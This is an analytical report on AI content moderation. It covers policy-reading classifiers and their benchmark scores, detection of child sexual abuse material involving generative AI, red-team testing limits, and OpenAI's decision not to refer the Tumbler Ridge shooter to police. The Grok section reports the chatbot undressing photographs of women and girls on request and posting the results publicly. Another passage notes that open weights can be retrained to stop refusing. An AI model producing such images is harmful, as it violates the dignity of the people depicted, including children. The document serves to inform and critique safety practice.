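Newer classifiers take two inputs, a written policy and the content to judge. A games forum with a rule about discussing cheats and a shop with a rule about fake reviews could both use the same model. If a rule proves too broad, a policy specialist can edit the text and test the new version the same day. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, work this way and output their reasoning. They are public versions of Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements.

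A policy-reading model has to follow the policy it receives, even when that policy differs from common opinion. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) taught a small model to do this by training it on policies that contradict each other. The same insult might break a strict hate-speech policy but be acceptable under a permissive one. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like will get one of these cases wrong, so it has to read the policy to do well.

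This training requires unusually clear policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues drafted a policy, asked a language model to reword it without changing its meaning, and had an automatic labelling system sort the same texts under both versions. Where the labels differed, they examined the text by hand and looked for an ambiguity in the policy. They revised the policy until the labels agreed closely. Some standards may never be clear enough for a machine to apply. Willner gives "this feels creepy" as an example.

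Zentropi tested a newer version of the model against its rivals and published the results in *CoPE-B-A4B*, last updated in May 2026. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and equal twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. The classifier in the earlier bullying example, with 80 percent precision and 72 percent recall, would score 0.76.

| Harm | CoPE-B | GPT-5.4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
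|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Hate speech | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Sexual content | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxic speech | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Drugs | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Violence | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Harassment | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

CoPE-B is far smaller and cheaper to run than GPT-5.4, so matching it would be impressive. Its higher average is less impressive because it depends on toxic speech, for which Zentropi used a policy it describes as unusual. Without that category, both models average 0.81. Zentropi also wrote the policies, prepared the labels and sells a service based on CoPE-B, which it has optimised only for American English.

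Harassment remains difficult to identify. CoPE-B detected 96 percent of it, but only 57 percent of the texts it flagged were harassment. Its precision would probably be lower on a live service, where harassment is rarer. The model and human reviewers both lack context that a written policy can't supply.

OpenAI ran a stricter test, in which a model had to judge each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every judgement was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 43.2 percent, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. This scoring makes the models look less accurate than they are. A model that was right 90 percent of the time on each of seven policies would get all seven right only 48 percent of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

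Conventional classifiers still have advantages. OpenAI found that one trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks. *SLM-Mod*, an academic comparison using 150,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, similarly found that small models trained on the communities' data were 11.5 percent more accurate on average than large models given no examples, possibly because a community's past decisions contain distinctions that nobody has written down.

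Reading a policy also takes time and computing power. For subjects such as self-harm and biology, OpenAI therefore uses a fast classifier to find anything that might be relevant and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages break a rule, and the classifier flags 990 of them along with 20,000 harmless ones. Safety Reasoner then reads about 21,000 messages instead of a million, but the ten violations the classifier missed never reach it. Even with measures like this, OpenAI has devoted as much as 16 percent of total computing to safety reasoning in some launches.

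In January 2026, Willner used Zentropi's tools to build a classifier for undressing requests in about an hour. People had by then used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to create sexualised images of real people on a large scale. He concluded that companies that fail to stop this have decided not to. He had tested the classifier on only one set of examples, all from X, and expected it to do somewhat worse on others. He also had a product to promote. But a company doesn't need a perfect classifier to block requests as plain as "undress", so he is probably right that technical difficulty was a poor excuse.

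### What happens to moderators

Willner told his Harvard audience that people are bad at content moderation, however well companies treat them, because they get tired, forget long rules and fall back on their own sense of what is acceptable. He recalled asking twelve experienced Facebook employees to classify child abuse images without conferring, and they agreed only about 40 percent of the time. When his team at OpenAI gave GPT-4 a written policy, the model matched more than 90 percent of his own decisions within a week or two. The comparison favors GPT-4, because the employees were measured against each other, while the model was measured against Willner alone, using a policy his team could keep adjusting.

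He expected job losses, especially at outsourcing firms, and more jobs supervising the new systems. He did not think the losses would necessarily be bad, because the work can be traumatic and outsourced staff on Airbnb's trust and safety teams stayed only about nine months on average. Moderators who need the wage might disagree, particularly if the new jobs go to policy specialists in another country.

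Companies still use people in moderation. Anthropic wants a manager for its moderation contractors, and Zentropi advises against using its model without human review when the stakes are high. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research on Reddit which found that automation moved human work towards monitoring the software, hearing appeals and adjusting the rules. Their own method follows this pattern, because people label only the few texts on which the two versions of a policy disagree.

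Policy specialists stand to gain the most. They used to write a rule, wait for engineers to train a classifier and then discover that it enforced a slightly different rule. Now they can test the rule themselves. Willner expects this to lead to more arguments about values, because a company that can enforce almost any rule accurately can no longer blame its technology for the results.

### Friction with the new AI teams

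In July 2024 the TrustCon conference held a session called "Trust & Safety x Responsible AI: Bridging the Gap". Callegari reports that Willner saw growing links between the two communities but also significant gaps in their safety practices. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, observed that there was plenty of research on AI safety but still little practical experience of how people could exploit AI products to cause harm. Trust and safety professionals have that kind of experience, though mostly with older products.

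ActiveFence's *Keeping Up with New Business Priorities* (2024) makes the stronger claim that companies passed over these professionals when assigning AI work. ActiveFence sells safety services to platforms and AI developers. One of its customers had set aside money in early 2023 to deal with generative AI, then learned that her company had given the job to a new responsible AI department. ActiveFence says it then saw the same thing happen to trust and safety leaders at other large technology companies, but it names none of them. The article also encourages readers to get involved in AI work, for which they might buy ActiveFence's services.

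ActiveFence's article describes one customer, a trust and safety team, that bought AI safety services it did not understand. The team kept the suppliers away from the company's AI team for fear of losing control, and eventually lost its place in the project. ActiveFence thinks each side lacks something. AI developers tend to concentrate on the model before launch, while trust and safety staff think about the whole service, including the people who will try to abuse it after launch. The article also mentions a large platform that was creating a team within trust and safety to run red-teaming, or adversarial testing, for the entire company.

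The evidence that some trust and safety leaders kept their influence is better because it names the companies. Thorn's *TrustCon 2024 Panel* (2024) describes how leaders at Google and Invoke, which makes image-generation software, persuaded their employers to commit to principles for preventing the use of generative AI in child sexual abuse. Thorn campaigns for the principles and invited people who had succeeded, so the panel can't establish how common success was.

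The difference may depend partly on a company's age. Large social platforms already had trust and safety departments when they set up AI teams, so executives had to choose which of the two would get the new work. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such departments, and hired people like Willner and Mearn to help build them.

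## Child safety work on generative AI

Nobody in either camp defends using AI to make sexual images of children. Neither camp built the system that companies use to find, report and remove such images, and much of that system is older than the camps' public quarrel. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has worked against abuse images online since 1996, and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) opened its reporting line, the CyberTipline, in 1998. Child safety is therefore a good place to see what trust and safety professionals add when everyone agrees about the harm.

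### Who does the work

Child safety staff at platforms and AI companies follow the usual trust and safety routine, but American law also requires their companies to report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of. The law doesn't require companies to look for it. Unlike outsiders, company staff can also change the product themselves.

Specialist bodies do work that no single company could do. NCMEC collects reports from companies and the public and makes them available to police in the United States and abroad. The IWF's analysts assess images that they find or the public reports, and get them removed. Thorn builds detection tools for platforms and software that helps investigators identify victims. It works closely with the industry. Its chief executive, Julie Cordua, discussed Thorn's use of AI at an OpenAI event (De Guzman, 2026, *OpenAI Forum*).

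Some groups exist only to campaign for new laws, but the IWF both campaigns and runs a hotline. In March 2026 it published record figures for AI-made abuse imagery together with a poll in which 82 percent of British adults thought the government must make sure "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The public usually hears the analysts' counts alongside a demand for legislation, though this is no reason to distrust the counts.

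### Hash matching and new images

Most CSAM detection relies on hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known illegal images. Altering one pixel completely changes an ordinary hash, so services use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the image changes slightly.

A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to a grey grid eight cells high and nine wide and records whether each cell is brighter than its right-hand neighbour, which gives 64 ones and zeros. Resizing the picture might flip three or four of them. A service compares the result with every hash on its list and might treat ten or fewer differences as a match. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 places on average, so false matches are rare. PhotoDNA, the Microsoft tool that many platforms use, is more elaborate but relies on the same idea.

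The method works well because offenders share the same images for years. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, images of one child have appeared in its submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list. By the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

A newly generated image has no earlier copy, so its hash won't match anything on the hash list. Analysts can add it once they find it, as the IWF does with realistic AI images, but by then the person responsible may have generated hundreds more. Kelley and colleagues recall that in 2023 a single viral meme led to NCMEC's first day with a million reports. Software could group those reports because they all concerned the same content. A million different generated images would be much harder to sort.

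Hash matching is still useful at AI companies. If someone uploads a known abuse image to an AI editor and asks for a variation, the company can recognise the upload before its model produces anything. For new images, the company needs a classifier, which makes more mistakes than hash matching.

### What the counts measure

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, and 1.5 million of them had some connection with generative AI. The table combines the figures in NCMEC's annual report with the breakdown in its *Generative AI (GAI)*.

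| AI-related reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports of possible CSAM in training data | more than 1.1 million |
| Other companies' reports of CSAM in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no text prompt included | more than 145,000 |
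| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |
| Some AI connection, but too little information to say what | more than 200,000 |

The number of AI-related reports rose about 22-fold in a year, from 67,000 in 2024. Without Amazon's reports, it rose about sixfold. Half of the non-Amazon reports don't explain how anyone used AI. About 182,000 reports concern a person who had, made or tried to make such material.

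Companies also fail to label many of the AI-generated files they send to NCMEC. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. A count based on the companies' labels would have missed at least nine in ten of the files that staff identified.

The IWF counts images and videos that its own analysts have judged to be criminal, so its figures can't meaningfully be added to NCMEC's. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), a bdnews24 report, states that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in that period, 40 percent more than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 total as 4,512. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives it as 4,586, which would make the increase 38 percent.

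The choice of 2025 as the base year matters more. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 15,036 AI-generated images and videos across 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 2025 figures and the 13 videos found in 2024 leaves about 7,000 still images for 2024, so the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443 in 2025, which made the IWF's total for that year a record. AI-generated images were only 1 percent of all the abuse images the IWF acted on that year.

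The IWF says its video count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, makes a similar point about every hotline in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). It expects better tools to lead more companies to report, so the numbers may rise even if the amount of abuse does not. The counts are good evidence that hotlines have more AI material to deal with, but they can't show how much exists.

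Children's own reports are another kind of evidence. Report Remove, a British service, helps young people get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. The number is small, but it includes only cases where a child knew about the image and asked for help, and many others will not have done so.

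### Cleaning the training data

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images, included links to child sexual abuse material. Developers had used parts of the dataset to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. Thiel could not lawfully collect and view the images, so he relied on hash matching and classifiers. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks, including some by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed about 1,000 of them.

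That is fewer than one suspected entry in a million, but Thiel's figure was a minimum, because many links no longer worked and hash matching finds only known images. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links using lists from child-protection groups. Developers could not use this method to clean models they had already trained, and people had downloaded many copies of those models.

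Even if developers removed every illegal image from the training data, a model may still be able to produce sexual images of children by combining what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. Thorn therefore advises developers to keep these kinds of images apart, for example by removing all sexual content from the training data for a model that can depict children. Removing that content makes the model worse at generating lawful adult content and possibly at depicting the human body.

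Amazon's 1.1 million reports show that at least one large company now scans its training data on a large scale. But NCMEC describes the files as potential CSAM, and the reports contained no information that would help police find an offender or a victim. The scanning may have kept illegal images out of Amazon's models without helping any of the children in those images.

### The 2024 commitments

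In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network for people who work on responsible technology, announced child safety commitments for AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI were among the first to sign. The companies promised to check training data for child sexual abuse material and report any they confirmed, to test whether models could produce it, to release models only after assessing this risk, and to keep improving their protections afterwards.

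The commitments are voluntary, and the progress reports Thorn has published rely mainly on what companies say about themselves. NCMEC provides an outside check on at least one promise by naming companies whose reports were often inadequate. It lists twelve companies that filed at least 100 reports in 2025 and, in more than half of them, left out the information needed to work out where the offence happened. The list includes Amazon's AI division, as well as Invoke, which had also adopted the principles.

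The list shows that a company can keep a commitment to detect and report while sending police very little they can use. It doesn't prove that either company broke its word. A company that finds an image in a dataset scraped from the web may not know who uploaded it, although it can usually pass on the web address where it found the file. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

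### Testing without breaking the law

A red-teamer who gets a model to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may be committing a crime, because British and American law prohibit making or possessing such images, and good intentions are not a general defence. A company therefore cannot ask its staff to try to generate such material, although it can ask them to try to get instructions for a bomb.

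Testers therefore have to work indirectly. They can use a version of the model that stops before generating an image, and check whether it refuses the request. They can also test separately whether a model produces adult nudity and whether it produces realistic children, and treat a model that does both as dangerous. Neither method shows how often a determined user would succeed, or whether a fix for one kind of request also works for similar ones.

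In its review of 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) welcomed a British government plan to let designated authorities test whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse imagery. It also pointed out that the law does not require companies to run such tests before release or share the results. The plan would protect approved testers from prosecution but would not require anyone to test. Limiting the exemption to approved bodies makes sense, because offenders might otherwise claim to be researchers, and images made in a test could leak. But a small developer would have to wait for one of those bodies to agree to test its model.

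As of 2025, US federal law had no exemption for AI testers. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* urges states to update their child-exploitation laws while "encouraging rigorous and robust safety efforts by responsible providers". Such updates could protect testers from state charges, but only Congress could remove the risk of federal charges.

### Release and the Grok case

A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can no longer check requests and images or ban accounts. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, teach it to depict a particular child, and run it at home, where no one else will see a log or receive a report.

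The IWF says that several open video models released in 2025 immediately became popular with offenders and may have contributed to the rise in videos. Its analysts also found subscription sites that offered models of different children. Some of these models clearly depicted known victims of abuse.

The Grok scandal was a different kind of failure because xAI controlled the whole service. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users replied to photographs of women and girls by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often did so and posted the result publicly in the same thread, so one request both created and distributed an image.

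The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate comes from a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images, so the figure for children is based on only about 100 pictures. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Even so, the estimate would have to be many times too high for the problem to look minor.

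X first limited image generation to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Any trust and safety team would have recognised the danger in a tool that altered strangers' photographs on request and published the results. Willner's classifier later showed that such requests were not hard to block. X.AI is among the twelve companies on NCMEC's list for 2025, though its reports have improved since.

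The European Union has since banned AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs, and AI systems for generating CSAM. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to a European Commission announcement that month. It was part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act, according to the National Law Review (July 2026).

It is too early to know how well regulators will enforce the ban. The ban should help most against companies that advertise these tools openly or sell them through app stores. It will do little about someone who runs an altered open model at home, because the AI Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Criminal law has to deal with such users, but the IWF says that AI-generated abuse imagery is not yet illegal in every member state and has called for a new directive to criminalise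 it throughout the Union.

### Detecting new images

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for finding CSAM that has no match on a hash list. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced it alongside guidance for developers, support for police investigators, and measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. The classifier is free, but organisations must apply and show that they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST connected the classifier to Coop, its free review software, so that small companies could meet both conditions.

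OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on material from past cases, using controlled access provided by NCMEC. OpenAI also published a model card, a document that explains how a model was built, how well it works and where it fails. ROOST says this was the first model card published for a CSAM classifier. Companies had been buying or borrowing such classifiers with little idea of how many abuse images the tools missed.

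The card revealed a serious weakness in the classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier caught about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for other racial groups. It is also weaker on the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

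Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing these results and say it should now investigate the cause. One of them, Camille François, works for ROOST, which helped OpenAI launch the tool, so the praise is not fully independent. But they are right that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers are better, because the companies that make them publish no comparable figures.

False alarms are also a concern. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures. Hash matching would not have flagged them, because it detects copies of known images and these were new. Google closed the father's account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, as Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022.

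### Whose arguments these are

The case against undressing apps is mainly ethical. A fake nude of a schoolgirl violates her dignity and her right to decide how others use her image, even though nobody touched her. The AI ethics camp makes the same argument about other uses of people's data. Its long-standing criticism of careless scraping applies directly to LAION-5B, and its work on bias applies to OpenAI's classifier. The model card also came from this camp, in a 2019 paper led by Margaret Mitchell, one of Rodriguez's co-authors.

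Consent is a weaker argument when the child in the image doesn't exist, so opponents of such images rely on other reasons. The model may have learned from pictures of real victims, and police may waste time searching for a child who was never there. The IWF adds that viewing the material can increase the risk that someone will go on to abuse a child, a causal claim that needs its own evidence. Detection also conflicts with the ethics camp's opposition to surveillance, because a service has to scan everyone's pictures to find a few offenders.

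The AI safety camp's arguments apply best to the release stage. Its members have long warned that developers can't recall published weights and should test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Offenders' use of open video models is a clear example of that danger. The camp has mostly worried about the most capable systems, but a modest image generator on a home computer is enough to make CSAM. A law that covered only the largest models would miss many of the tools offenders use.

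Much of the daily work owes little to the camps concerned with AI bias or the loss of human control. In 2025 NCMEC identified about 53,000 reports that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger, roughly one in 400 of all it received. Finding them depends on removing duplicates, labelling files, working out which country a report concerns and persuading companies to fill in the form properly. These tasks rest on criminal law and decades of practice, and people can do them well without holding a view on either issue.

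Child safety work is strong evidence that trust and safety professionals have expertise and institutions, but weaker evidence that they have their own position on AI risk. The law has already settled whether the content should exist, a question that divides reviewers in other areas. A company that sees a user threaten violence in a chat has no list of known cases like those used in child safety work, and often has no legal duty to report the threat.

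## When an AI company should report a user to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had broken its rules by describing gun violence, but did not tell the police. Eight months later that user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The dispute over the case is about police referral, a company's decision to report a user to the police on its own initiative.

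### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral. They banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. The company discovered it only after her name became public.

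On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that about a dozen employees had debated her messages in June 2025. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered reporting her.

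Sam Altman apologised in an April letter to the town (Fortune, 2026), writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (CP24, 2026). Seven families sued that month, and 30 more people who had been at the school sued in September. British Columbia sued on September 21. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

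According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The most serious allegation is that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled them. British Columbia also alleges that leaders rejected an internal recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

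Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision, and denied that public relations had played any part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the statement Bond quotes, he doesn't say whether investigators recommended a report. The Journal's reporting supports the claim that some employees wanted one, but the claim that Lehane's team overruled them rests on the complaints, and OpenAI denies it.

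OpenAI first argued in court that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. In British Columbia, OpenAI is fighting the privacy commissioner's order to hand over documents about the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

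On December 3 a federal judge in California ordered Van Rootselaar's chat logs to be released on December 8, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Anyone who uses the logs to judge the reviewers will have to separate the messages they could see in June 2025 from those she sent later.

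### How a referral threshold works

A reviewer considering a referral usually looks for four things: a specific threat rather than venting, an identifiable target, imminent violence, and the means to carry it out. "I could kill everyone at work" has a rough target but may be only venting. A user who names a manager, says he will kill him on Friday and asks how to load the pistol he has just bought meets all four criteria.

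Social platforms faced this decision long before chatbots existed, and American law shaped their answer. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to disclose users' messages, but it allows but does not require them to tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Facebook's published rules said the company would work with police when it saw a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

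A chatbot conversation usually has no other witness, so the company may be the only one that knows about a threat. But people also use chatbots to write thrillers, ask about the news and describe thoughts they would never act on. The company sees far more of what its users are thinking than a social platform does, and much of it looks alarming.

OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed a referral to the police when reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that year. The current policy, in *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026), still requires an imminent and credible risk, but no longer requires the user to have mentioned the target, means and timing. Trained staff first review a flagged account in context. They pass the most serious cases to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria and can consult mental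 health and behavioural experts.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's account under the new criteria. That is easy to say in hindsight, and it would be more useful to know how many other accounts looked just as alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If there were only five, OpenAI's old rule was plainly too strict, but if there were 5,000, the decision was much harder than it looks now.

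Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI had agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new criteria. That review might have supplied such a number. OpenAI didn't confirm the agreement when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. The company also didn't answer when Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

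OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose one in a million of them is seriously preparing to attack someone, which makes 1,200 dangerous people. Suppose also a classifier catches 99 percent of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. These rates are invented and probably generous.

In a week, the classifier flags about 1,190 dangerous users and 1.2 million harmless ones, so roughly one flag in a thousand is correct. At ten minutes per account, the company would need about 5,000 full-time reviewers to check them all.

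Suppose the reviewers correctly identify 95 percent of the dangerous users who reach them and mistakenly flag only 1 percent of the harmless ones. That leaves about 1,130 dangerous users and 12,000 harmless ones. If the company reported them all, about 11 of every 12 reports would be wrong, even though both the software and the reviewers had low error rates. If only one user in ten million were dangerous, fewer than one report in 100 would be right.

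The company could ask for stronger evidence before it reports a user. The table shows three possible standards for the reviewers, with the classifier unchanged. The last row is the case just described.

| Standard for a report | Share of flagged dangerous users reported | Share of flagged harmless users reported | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Dangerous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
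| Strict | 50% | 0.01% | 594 | 120 | 606 |
| Moderate | 80% | 0.1% | 950 | 1,200 | 250 |
| Loose | 95% | 1% | 1,129 | 12,000 | 71 |

Moving from the strict standard to the moderate one catches 356 more dangerous people and reports 1,080 more harmless ones, or about three harmless people for each dangerous one. Moving from the moderate standard to the loose one catches another 178 dangerous people but reports 10,800 more harmless ones, or about 61 for each. Someone could therefore reasonably support the first change and oppose the second.

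Whether 61 wrong reports are too many depends on what the police do with them. If an officer checks a database and closes the file, most people would accept the wrong reports for the chance to stop a murder. If armed officers arrive at night, some of the people wrongly reported may be hurt, and the company can't reverse that mistake the way it can restore a deleted post.

Police can also better tell which users are dangerous, because they know things the company doesn't. The Wall Street Journal reported that officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Suppose police records contain such a warning for half of the dangerous people in the loose row and 2 percent of the harmless ones. Checking the records would flag about 564 dangerous people and 240 harmless ones, so 70 percent of those flagged would be dangerous.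 But the company would still have to give police all 13,000 names for them to check.

The same history makes it uncertain whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police already knew about her, and either they had returned the guns, they had let someone else return them, or she had found others. But they apparently didn't know what she had been telling ChatGPT, and knowing might have changed how they handled the next call.

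### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also didn't say how many accounts it had reviewed, which countries the referrals went to or how many led to charges.

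Without those figures the count is hard to interpret. Even the strict standard in the table would produce 714 reports in a single week, far more than the 200 OpenAI made in three months. Dangerous users may be much rarer than one in a million, OpenAI may be applying a stricter standard than any in the table, or its systems may be missing most of the people they should catch. If the next count is 400, the increase could reflect more violence, better detection or a lower threshold.

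OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as evidence. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

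His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Investigators should see both sides, because a reply can change the meaning of the next message, especially if the user and ChatGPT are writing a story together. The referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail. It can't be one of the 200 because, judging by the dates, he was arrested around June 20, before the third quarter began.

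OpenAI publishes more precise figures for other kinds of reports and requests. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026 and 28 emergency requests for user data from governments. The comparison with violence referrals is not entirely fair, because American law requires companies to report child abuse material and NCMEC provides a standard channel. But a company could still publish an exact total of its violence referrals.

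OpenAI's Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may fill some of the gaps. It will cover the second half of 2026, and OpenAI has promised a new edition every six months. The company says the report will include data on how well its safeguards work, but hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

The changes announced in October also limit what ChatGPT will discuss. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chatbot will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and won't reconstruct how an attacker obtained weapons. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even if they show no violent intent. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on hurting people, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, parents with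 linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

These limits avoid the base-rate problem by applying to everyone, or to all teenagers, so nobody has to identify the dangerous user first. They burden each person only slightly, but they affect many harmless people, including historians and students who want to understand a massacre.

### Arguments over a duty to warn

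The plaintiffs want the courts to recognise a legal duty. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). In that case, *Tarasoff* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he planned to kill a young woman. The therapist alerted campus police, who soon released the man, and nobody warned the woman before he killed her. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including Van Rootselaar.

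OpenAI replies, correctly, that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. But that doesn't settle whether a company that receives the same kind of confidences should have a similar duty. A bigger difficulty for Stacey is that California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning in June 2025, and if Van Rootselaar never indicated whom she might attack, even a therapist might not have been liable.

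OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. By November it wanted the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits on these and other grounds. The free-speech argument is better suited to claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar than to the claim that employees should have called the police. A court could find that the First Amendment protects everything the chatbot wrote and still decide that the company should have made the call.

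Legislators could create a duty without waiting for the courts. The Government of British Columbia (2026) has called for clear reporting thresholds that would apply to all AI companies in Canada. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, notes that restricting young people's access to chatbots wouldn't settle what a company should do when it detects alarming behaviour. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. A common rule would at least prevent a company from changing its threshold without telling anyone.

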